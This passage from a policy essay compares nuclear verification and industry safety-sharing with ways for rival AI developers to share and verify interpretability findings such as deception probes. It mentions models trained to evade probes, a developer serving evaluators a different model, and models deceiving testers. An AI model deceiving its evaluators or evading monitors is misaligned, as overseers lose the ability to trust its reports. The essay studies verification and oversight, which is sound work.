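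The Chinese case also shows how long ties between scientists can last. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety, and was eager to learn when cooperation began in the years after the opening of the early 1970s. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and drew on those old relationships. It dealt with subjects such as protection against nuclear terrorism, which are much less sensitive than warhead locks.

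Official cooperation on nuclear security has since broken down, but the experts still meet. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that it held an unofficial dialogue with two Chinese organisations in July 2026. They met outside Beijing, at a centre that the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Which interpretability methods resemble the early locks?

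The probe that detected the sleeper agent is the closest match to the weapon locks. The recipient can build one from its own model's activations, and the sender can explain how without mentioning its own models. Alibaba's score for finding a language feature is equally easy to separate from any particular model.

Sparse autoencoders are harder. The equations fit on half a page, but a good result depends on many choices that papers tend to leave out. For example, Alibaba has not published its cutoff for extreme activations, though this is a secret rather than tacit knowledge, because Alibaba could write it down in one line. Judging whether a label fits its feature is closer to tacit knowledge, and so is grouping related features in an attribution graph, which Anthropic's researchers did by hand.

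The need for tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier for interpretability than it was for the locks. Soviet engineers could not practise on an American warhead, but a researcher in Shanghai can practise on Gemma or Llama and compare her results with published ones. The Fudan team learned circuit tracing well enough to extend it to attention without having access to Haiku. However, outsiders cannot practise on the largest closed models, and some of the relevant know-how, such as how to train transcoders at that scale, probably exists only inside a few companies.

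Work on a particular closed model is more like the later locks. Suppose a foreign team with remote internal access is searching for the warning sign that precedes insecure code. It finds a strange feature, active on half of its prompts, that might be the warning sign or might be left over from a training dataset. The developer's staff could settle this in a minute, but only by revealing something about how they trained the model. Limiting how much data leaves the server doesn't restrict what an engineer says on a call. Ding's argument about trust applies most directly to these conversations, which would also give a government the most reason to be nervous.

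The locks became harder to share as designers built them into the weapon, and the same could happen to interpretability methods. A probe that a developer runs on a finished model is easy to describe on its own. But Alibaba's penalty against switching languages is already part of training, and a developer who used a similar method on a closed model would have to reveal more about the model's training to explain the method exactly. If such methods become common, interpretability work will be harder to share in ten years than it is now. This is a guess, and better automatic tools could also reduce the know-how people need.

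### Where the parallel breaks down

Unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, an interpretability finding can help someone build a more capable model, as Engram did, so A is not reliably close to zero. The locks did make American commanders willing to spread their weapons more widely, however, which makes the difference smaller.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of the locks and warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer must not also advance its capabilities. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. This seems right for anything that requires hands-on help with a closed model, but it is probably too cautious for basic methods, since China can already read most of them. The suggestion is also in tension with another lesson RAND takes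 from the same history, that contact between technical experts can be critical to later cooperation, because experts who discuss only protocols and reporting will not learn much about one another's technical judgement.

Secrecy also protects a probe less well than it protects a lock. The owner of a lock can explain the mechanism to an enemy and stay safe as long as the code is secret. The nearest equivalent in interpretability would be to share the method for building a probe and keep one's own prompts and directions private. But a developer that knows only the general method could still train a model to evade probes of that kind.

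The largest difference is that the locks were a more mature technology than interpretability tools are. An engineer can type in a wrong code and see whether the weapon stays disarmed, and by 1964 American designers had shown that they could make a weapon disable itself if someone tampered with the lock. Nobody can test a probe for deception as directly, because nobody has a reliable supply of models that became deceptive without researchers causing it. A rival might deploy a dangerous model because the probe found nothing, in which case p would be negative and sharing the probe would have made the sender less safe. A laboratory that sends a method to a rival therefore has a selfish reason to include the cases in which the method failed.

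## Warhead inspection: checking a claim without seeing the design

American officials could describe a warhead lock without describing the warhead, but inspectors have a harder job. To confirm that a sealed container holds plutonium from a weapon, they have to measure the plutonium, and the measurements can reveal how the weapon works. Checking a claim about a closed AI model raises the same difficulty.

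### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not ratify it until 1990, largely because they disagreed about how to measure each other's explosions. In 1988 they tried their methods together on two nuclear tests, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

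The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a separate hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom upwards. Electrical pulses sent down the cable bounced back from the crushed end, and the timing of the echoes showed how fast the shock was spreading. The shock from a bigger explosion spreads faster, so its speed could be used to estimate the explosion's size. The method needed great precision, because near 150 kilotons a one-metre error in the distance changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

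In a statement on the day of the second test, the US government declared that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). CORRTEX was the method the US preferred, but the Soviet side was apparently satisfied too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) attributes the treaty's ratification in December 1990 to the success of the experiments. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was personal contact with American nuclear physicists.

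### Three questions about plutonium

Eight years later Mikhailov, by then Russia's minister of atomic energy, helped to start a more difficult project, the Trilateral Initiative. *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* (Nicholas, 2023) dates the launch to 17 September 1996, when Mikhailov met the US energy secretary and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Russia and the United States both had plutonium left over from dismantled weapons. The IAEA would monitor some of it permanently, so that neither country could put it back into weapons.

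IAEA inspectors normally measure everything about nuclear material, down to its impurities. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains why they couldn't do so here. The three parties considered every measurement method they could find and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so the two governments could not just trust the inspectors with that data.

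They agreed instead on an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and reveals only an agreed result. It would answer three questions:

1. Does the container hold plutonium?
2. Is it weapons-grade, with no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239?
3. Does its mass exceed a threshold agreed for the site?

The first two questions can be answered with a gamma-ray detector, because each form of plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. The third also requires a neutron counter. Atoms of plutonium-240 split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number of these bursts indicates how much plutonium-240 is present. Suppose the neutron count corresponds to 231 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that plutonium-240 makes up 6.6% of the total. The container then holds 231 / 0.066 = 3,500 grams of plutonium. If the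 threshold is 2 kilograms, this mass is above it, and the inspector sees only "yes".

Fixing the threshold beforehand is important because an inspector who could keep changing it could work out the mass from yes-or-no answers alone. If the mass lay between 2 and 6 kilograms, each well-chosen question would halve the range, and ten would narrow it to about 4 grams. An evaluator who can keep resetting the threshold on a probe of an AI model can closely estimate the probe's score in the same way.

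Answers to the three questions also would not have proved that anyone had dismantled a weapon. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* lists four levels of ambition that the parties considered, from accepting only unclassified material to following warheads from the moment they leave their missiles. The parties chose the second level, which accepted classified material without trying to show that it came from a warhead. Any sufficiently large lump of weapons-grade plutonium would have passed, which was good enough for locking plutonium away.

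### The device at Sarov

Russian scientists at the weapons laboratory in Sarov built a working system, the AVNG, with American funding. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Livke and colleagues) describes a shielded enclosure with the detectors and computers inside and a panel of red and green lights outside. The system had no permanent memory for measurements, and it wiped its working memory after each session or if anything unexpected happened.

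An inspector who sees only lights can't tell a good measurement from a faulty one. The designers therefore added an open mode, in which a monitor showed the full data for known, unclassified plutonium. The system entered this mode only if the container had special grooves in its sides, so nobody could switch to it with a classified item inside.

In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated the AVNG to American observers over three days. These were the plutonium sources they measured, with the lights that each should produce:

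| Source | Plutonium present? | Weapons-grade? | Over 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

They also tried an imitation made of other radioactive materials. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the lights were correct every time and that the system shut itself down when someone opened a door or cut the power.

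The Americans had to follow this from a conference room because the device was in a secure area. Each afternoon they watched videos of the morning's measurements. To guard against a film made in advance, they handed over an unpredictable object each day, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the video. They also asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera, and once chose which source came next. A foreign evaluator can do much the same with a closed model by choosing prompts at the last minute.

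The demonstration left out the hardest cases. Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of a fourth source, whose mass of 2 kilograms and ratio of 0.10 were exactly at the thresholds. The only test in secure mode used a known source, with the groove filled in so that the system would treat it as secret. American experts had gone further in August 2001, when they showed a Russian delegation a similar system measuring a classified plutonium item, according to *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts*.

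### Why nobody put the system into use

The new Bush and Putin administrations ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002, deciding, in Shea's later summary, to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". The two sides had also disagreed about what to submit for inspection. The US wanted to submit whole weapon components, while Russia wanted to melt its own into two-kilogram balls first. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had meanwhile drawn attention away from the project.

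*Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew 2021) lists three problems that were still open at the end: how much verification would cost, when material would count as permanently unusable for weapons, and how to authenticate the equipment. Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have solved all three with more time. That seems likely for the cost, which one unofficial estimate put at $10 million a year. Authenticating the equipment was a harder problem, and Shea had called it the IAEA's most challenging task.

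The host had to be sure that the box leaked nothing, and the inspectors had to be sure that no hidden switch could make it turn green for an empty container. Whichever side supplied the box, the other would want to take it apart. If the IAEA supplied it, the host would use secret methods to do this and might never return it. One proposal was for the host to build several copies, so that the IAEA could take one away to examine and seal the rest until it needed them.

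Mayhew and Shea both regard the Initiative as a technical success that politicians abandoned. They are largely right, but success is easier to claim because the system never had to settle a real dispute. For instance, nobody had agreed what would happen if a genuine container produced a red light.

### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

Inspectors could check that an item is a warhead by comparing it with another warhead they believe to be genuine. An ordinary comparison would require storing detailed measurements of the genuine warhead on a computer that both sides would again have to trust. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid this by adapting the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

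*ZKPs* (2020) explains the method with photographic film. The host secretly exposes a film to the inverse of the warhead's X-ray image and seals it in a box. When the real image is added, it cancels the inverse, and the inspector sees a uniformly grey film. If the item differs from the genuine one, part of its shape shows up.

The proposal used detectors that count neutrons passing through the item. Suppose the host and inspector agree that each of two detectors should end at 5,000 counts. A genuine item adds 1,000 counts to the first and 3,000 to the second. Only the host knows these numbers, and it secretly preloads the detectors with 4,000 and 2,000. A genuine item then brings both to 5,000, as agreed, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

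Suppose the host presents an altered item that adds 1,400 counts to the first detector, bringing the total to 5,400. An expected count of 5,000 has a standard deviation of √5,000, or about 71, so the result is more than five standard deviations too high. The inspector can reject the item.

The preloads must also vary randomly. If the host loaded exactly 4,000 every time, only the 1,000 counts from the item would vary, with a standard deviation of about 32. An inspector who saw many repeated measurements could work out the secret 1,000 from that spread. When the preload varies the way a real count does, the standard deviation is 71 whatever the item contributes.

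A dishonest host could still preload 3,600 to make the altered item come out at 5,000. The inspector prevents this by choosing at random. The host prepares two sealed sets of detectors that should be identical, and the inspector decides which set to use on the genuine item and which on the new one. If the host has rigged one set for the altered item, the first detectors show:

| Inspector's choice | Genuine item | Altered item |
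|---|---|---|
| Rigged set on the altered item | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Rigged set on the genuine item | 4,600 | 5,400 |

A host that rigs one set of detectors escapes detection half the time. Rigging both sets would be worse for the host, because the genuine item would then always show 4,600. If the inspector repeats the test ten times with fresh detectors, a host that rigs one set each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of never being caught.

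This method keeps the design secret only if the host is honest and careful. An inspector who sees a count of 5,400 learns that something adds 400 too many, and a genuine warhead could produce such a difference by accident if it is badly aligned. The inspector also needs a genuine warhead to start with. One solution is to pick one at random from the missiles on active duty, since a state is unlikely to arm those with fakes.

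Two early experiments gave encouraging results, though neither used a real warhead. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes an experiment that fired neutrons at patterns of steel and aluminium cubes and detected when a pattern had changed. The detectors recorded neutrons as bubbles in a gel, so they had no electronics for either side to tamper with. In 2018 Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian at MIT tested a related method that detects particular isotopes and uses a metal foil of secret composition to mask the signal. It distinguished stand-ins for genuine warheads from stand-ins for fake ones.

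### Proving a result about a hidden model

Digital secrets suit this approach better than physical ones. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking warheads in which a state could prove that it is complying with a treaty without disclosing its operational data. A developer could do something similar with a model:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights. This is a short string of characters computed from the weights and a secret random number. Outsiders can't work out the weights from it, and the developer can't later substitute other weights that match it.
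2. The evaluator chooses the prompts, and the two sides agree on the probe.
3. The developer runs the model and publishes the result, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or the activations.

The developer has to commit before it sees the prompts, because otherwise it could prepare a model for them, much as a host could preload detectors for a particular fake.

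These proofs also depend on random choices. Suppose a hidden table of weights has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), and the developer claims it turns the input (4, 2) into the output (6, 10). The evaluator picks two random numbers, 3 and 5. Three times the first output plus five times the second is 68. The developer combines the rows in the same way, which gives (11, 12), and 11 × 4 + 12 × 2 is also 68. If the developer had claimed (6, 11), the first sum would have been 73, and the two results would not have matched. With random numbers from a large enough range, a false output almost never passes. One such check can cover a table with millions of weights. In a real proof, further cryptography hides the combined row and ties it to the commitment.

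The evaluator can't build the probe without the model's activations, and a developer that builds it might choose a direction that detects nothing, a problem the warhead inspectors did not have. A better proof would also show that the developer built the probe by the agreed recipe, using the committed model and agreed pairs of prompts. The direction could stay secret. With 100 pairs, this would add 200 runs of the model to the proof.

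### What such proofs cost

Proving that a model produced a result takes thousands of times as long as running the model, though proving times have fallen quickly. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (2025) brought the time for the much smaller GPT-2 below 25 seconds. *zkPyTorch* (2025), a more general tool, took about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

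At the last of these speeds, proving the results of 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each would take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. The developer could halve the time if the probe reads a layer in the middle of the model, because the proof can stop there, and it could split the prompts among many machines. This is already practical for a small model. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, Llama 3.1 405B would need about two hours per token and nearly two days for a single prompt. A developer might accept that for a few decisive tests, but is unlikely to accept it for the open-ended searching that interpretability researchers usually do.

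Rounding is also a problem. Proof systems work with whole numbers, while developers normally run models with fractions, so the developer has to convert the model first. The converted model usually gives almost the same answers, but rounding could move a probe score across the threshold if it was already close.

### What a proof would leave open

Neither a proof nor an enclave shows that the developer is selling the same model. The evaluator could check this by putting questions to the public service, keeping the answers, and later demanding proofs for a random selection. If a tenth of the answers came from a different model, 50 such checks would have a 0.9⁵⁰ chance, or about 0.5%, of missing it. The developer would have to fix the random numbers that the service uses to choose words, and both sides would have to allow for rounding. The developer could recognise the evaluator's account and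 treat it differently, so the questions should come from ordinary customers' accounts.

A proof also doesn't show that the probe measures what its label claims. The plutonium detectors were based on well-understood physics, whereas the evidence for a deception probe comes from a few experiments with models that researchers had made deceptive on purpose. If the probe responds to the style of a prompt and not to deception, the developer could prove that it computed the scores correctly even though they don't measure deception. Findings with a proof would still be better than findings that outsiders cannot check at all, because other researchers could debate what the probe measures without wondering whether the developer had reported its scores honestly.

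Mathematical proofs require the least trust in equipment. The evaluator can check one on its own computer, with software it wrote itself, and doesn't need to rely on a secure enclave or its manufacturer. The evaluator still has to trust the cryptography, and rival governments may prefer different standards. The warhead-tracking prototype combines hash functions, the formulas that produce its commitments, including the Russian standard, GOST. A well-designed combination of two hash functions stays secure as long as either one is sound, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could each contribute the one it trusts.

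To check a proof, the evaluator normally has to know which calculation it covers, including the number of layers in the model and their width. A developer that keeps these details secret, as Anthropic does for Haiku, would have to disclose them or use a more elaborate proof that hides them too.

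## Reactor operators and airlines: competitors who share safety findings

Reactor operators and airlines each see mainly their own failures, and the failure that could have warned one of them of an accident may have happened to another operator. Their problem is more ordinary than that of warhead inspectors, who need proof because each side suspects the other of cheating.

In 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, cooling water escaped, and much of the fuel melted. The same kind of failure had occurred in eleven other cases, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, but the industry had not shared the experience. Airlines had also failed to share a warning before a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood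 an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's.

### How reactor operators review one another

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to police safety at their own plants. After Chernobyl, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a worldwide counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in Moscow in 1989. Every commercial operator is a member, as WANO's managing director George Felgate noted in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2011). Members have a selfish reason to help one another. *The global nuclear safety regime* (Meserve, 2009) explains that an accident anywhere turns public opinion against reactors everywhere, so every country's nuclear industry depends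 partly on safety elsewhere.

WANO's main tool is the peer review, in which people who do the same jobs at other plants come and watch. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, describe how it worked at the time:

1. A plant asks for a review, and its manager counts as the customer.
2. The team observes work in selected areas and notes anything that departs from the plant's own standards or the industry's.
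3. The team discusses each observation until it agrees on how important it is, then groups the observations under a few headings.
4. The plant receives a confidential report and makes its own improvements, while the reviewers take good ideas home.

The reviewers rely on experience of incidents at their own plants rather than on an explicit model of what makes a plant safe, so much of what they pass on is tacit knowledge.

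The IAEA runs similar reviews, but governments agree to them and the results often become public. Wahlström and colleagues think this tends to make the reports "quite diplomatic". WANO signs a confidentiality agreement with each member, which covers good findings as well as bad ones. After the Fukushima accident, its governors debated at length whether to publish the reviews and decided against it, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*. WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, argued that reviewers can be much blunter in private and that plant staff would hide their weaknesses if the results became public. He is probably right about the staff, but outsiders can't tell a harsh review from a lenient one or find out whether the plant fixed anything.

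WANO also circulates reports on events. The most serious category, *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*, includes recommendations that members are expected to carry out, and later review teams check whether they did. WANO issued one six days after the tsunami struck Fukushima in March 2011, asking members to check whether they could cope with floods and a total loss of power. By August, according to Felgate, every commercial plant except the two at Fukushima had replied. The most common gap, listed 218 times, was equipment that a plant would need after an earthquake but that had no earthquake rating.

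### What Fukushima revealed

In 1999, a flood disabled safety equipment at two of the four reactors at Blayais in France. WANO issued two reports on the flood, one with recommendations for all operators. INPO (2012), in its study of the Fukushima accident, found that staff at Fukushima Daiichi had decided the reports didn't apply to them because wind and river conditions had caused the French flood, whereas their plant was on the ocean and already designed for high winds. The plant's owner, TEPCO, routinely marked a foreign report "no action needed" if the direct cause of the event was absent from its own plants. Had they not dismissed the reports, staff might have discussed the changes made at Blayais, such as watertight doors. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) reports that European countries significantly strengthened their plants after Blayais, and concludes that TEPCO could and should have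 done the same.

TEPCO did learn from its own accidents. After an earthquake hit another of its plants in 2007, it built earthquake-resistant emergency buildings at all its stations, which INPO considers vital to the response in 2011. TEPCO's managers seem to have accepted lessons much more easily when they came from the company's own experience.

Governments had shared the relevant warnings too. Since 1981 nuclear regulators have run an international database of reactor events, which uses standard codes so that others can search for similar events. After Fukushima, a group of regulators searched it for events with the same features. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on Fukushima Daiichi NPP Precursor Events* (2014) concludes that the database already contained the main types of failure, including flooding and loss of power, though never in that combination or with that severity. The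 weak point was acting on the lessons, which the group could circulate but only owners and national regulators could put into practice. There were also so many lessons that plants struggled to decide which to address first.

According to WANO's own figures from 2011, about 30 reactors were sending in no event reports, although the target was one per reactor per year. Twenty-one stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. Felgate also reported that 62% of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reports that WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, called the industry overconfident and said WANO had applied past lessons to running reactors but not yet to designing them.

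WANO responded with twelve projects, which Prozesky describes in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on*. It now reviews plants every four years, with a follow-up after two. Review teams examine emergency plans and company headquarters as well as plants, and rate each plant from 1 to 5. They also consider a reactor's design, but WANO still doesn't evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it.

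### How aviation shares its failures

Airlines, manufacturers and regulators share findings publicly after an accident and confidentially the rest of the time. The public exchange follows Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries of the airline, the aircraft's registration, its designer and its manufacturer may each send a representative with technical advisers. An American manufacturer's engineers can explain a part to Indonesian investigators without publishing the drawings. The final report should be public, and its purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. Cockpit recordings and witness statements normally stay out of other proceedings, unless the authorities decide that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to future investigations.

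Sharing safety findings works even between rival countries, up to a point. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022, American investigators helped Chinese investigators read the voice recorder in Washington, but three years later China had still not published a final report.

The confidential part covers flights that had no serious accident. Airliners record hundreds of measurements, such as speed, height and engine power, and many airlines put this data into a common pool. In the American programme, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airlines began in 2007, a non-profit called MITRE holds the data. The pool leaves out details that would link a recording to a particular flight or crew. An airline can compare its own record with the combined one, but it cannot look up a competitor's. The International Air Transport Association runs a similar pool for airlines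 around the world.

Suppose 20 airlines each make 1,000 landings a year at the same airport, and each gets two warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground. Any one airline might attribute its two warnings to chance. If the airlines pool their data, they have 40 warnings to compare, and if most of them occurred at the same point on the approach, the route is a more likely cause than the pilots.

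The people who report need protection too. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences, so since 1976 NASA has collected their reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then puts many reports in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The FAA also promises not to use an airline's pooled flight data to punish it, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

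### Did sharing make reactors and aircraft safer?

American reactors' performance improved greatly. Industry slides published by CSIS (2011), a Washington think tank, credit INPO and self-regulation with raising a typical plant's output from 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to 91%, and with cutting automatic shutdowns from seven a year to none. But the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, links the improvement to its own reforms, such as placing at least two resident inspectors at every plant. Meserve credits better training, maintenance and diagnostic technology. Companies also had a commercial motive, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

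These causes are hard to separate because every operator belongs to WANO, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Only about half of the world's plants had hosted a peer review by early 2000, so a researcher could compare plants reviewed early with those reviewed late. But plants chose when to request a review, and the keenest may already have been the safest. The effect of regulation is also hard to measure. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), which examines whether closer scrutiny made American plants safer, states that its data and methods cannot credibly identify the cause.

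A 1998 MIT study modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns, as Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. But INPO has also persuaded companies to shut plants down or delay opening them, and the industry's insurer takes its ratings into account, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Some of its success may therefore come from pressure rather than shared findings. Felgate reported that worldwide performance had levelled off in the five years before 2011 and that the gap between the best and worst quarters of plants had not closed. This is disappointing because the system is meant to help weaker plants learn from stronger ones.

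In aviation, too, it is hard to tell how much sharing safety findings has reduced deaths. American officials and airlines calculate that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the US fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The American pool of flight data began only in 2007, so it can't explain most of that fall. Accident reports probably contributed, because a joint team of government and industry used them to choose which dangers to tackle. But in the same years airlines also installed equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which would have saved lives regardless of how the industry shared its data.

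Individual cases are better evidence of how sharing works. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA warned within weeks that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft push its nose down, and told pilots how to respond. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first. As with Blayais, the warning arrived but the response was inadequate. Sharing findings seems necessary to prevent some accidents, but it is far from sufficient.

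### A register of interpretability findings

AI developers could keep a similar register of what they find inside their models. Bengio and colleagues call for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, and for competitors to share information where needed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four American companies, has had an agreement since 2025 for its members to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. A findings register would go further by including signs that a developer noticed in testing, before any harm occurred. An entry about an internal sign that preceded deception could contain the following:

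| Part of the finding | What goes into the register | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its general type and a rough size range | Its name, number of layers and width |
| The behaviour | A description of the deception and of the kind of test | The exact test questions |
| The sign | The recipe for a probe, and its position as a fraction of the model's depth | The direction itself |
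| The evidence | Rates of detection and false alarms, and the effect of deleting the direction | The raw activations |
| The limits | Cases in which the probe failed | Training data and plans for new models |

Recipients also need the false-alarm rate. Suppose the sign appears in 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, and the model deceives once in 1,000 answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. A recipient told only the 90% figure would badly overestimate the probe's reliability.

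NASA's system is probably a better model for the register than WANO's. WANO keeps both the source and the content of its reviews confidential, whereas NASA hides the source but publishes much of the content. A public entry would reach developers in China and the United States equally, without waiting for the two governments to decide what their incident channel is for. An independent body could keep the sources' identities confidential and remove commercial details, which would also reduce the risk of breaching competition law. Some entries, such as one that shows attackers how to switch off a model's refusals, would have to stay confidential for a while.

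Anonymity would be harder than in aviation. Hundreds of airlines fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, and an insider could often guess which of them had reported something. Totals can also reveal a single company's figures. If four developers together report 40 cases of deception, any three of them can add up their own cases and subtract to find the fourth's.

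Developers will also want some assurance that regulators won't punish them for what they report. A fair rule would protect a company that reports a warning sign from its own testing, but not one that has concealed harm to the public. Companies would mostly report minor findings to the register if they had no protection, but too much protection would let them keep selling a model after reporting a dangerous fault in it.

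Reactor operators and airlines also have less reason than AI developers to keep problems quiet, because they mostly run machines that other companies designed. An airline that reports a problem with a Boeing aircraft reveals little proprietary information of its own, whereas an AI developer that reports a problem inside its model is describing its own product.

### Would one model's fault warn another's developer?

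WANO's reports are useful because reactors have so much in common. In any of them, the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if the cooling fails. Aircraft of the same type share parts, so a cracked bolt on one is a reason to inspect the others. Learning from other operators gets harder as designs diverge, even in the nuclear industry. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others were unsure whether rules developed for large conventional reactors would suit theirs.

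AI products from different companies come closest to sharing a part when they are built on the same open-weight model. A hidden trigger in that model may survive in all of them, so a warning about one product is a good reason to check the rest. Separately trained models have no such connection, and the evidence that they represent things in the same way is still weak, so a warning sign found in one may not exist in another.

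A register could help answer this question if its members reported back. Suppose 20 developers each build the probe from the recipe and test it on new prompts, at a threshold that a useless probe would pass 5% of the time. If all the probes were useless, about one would pass by luck. If 14 pass, the sign is probably common to many models. If only one or two pass, other developers can learn little about their own models from the entry, although a failure could also mean the recipe left something out.

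Under Annex 13, a country that receives a safety recommendation from a foreign investigation has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. It would help if a developer that received an entry likewise had to report whether it had looked for the sign and what it had found. TEPCO's reasons for setting aside the Blayais reports would have looked much weaker if the company had been required to defend them to the French.

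After Fukushima, INPO advised asking whether the same consequences could arise in some other way, even if the original cause is absent. Similarly, when one company's model has deceived its testers, a developer that can't find the sign in its own model should still run the same test, because its model might deceive testers through a different internal process.
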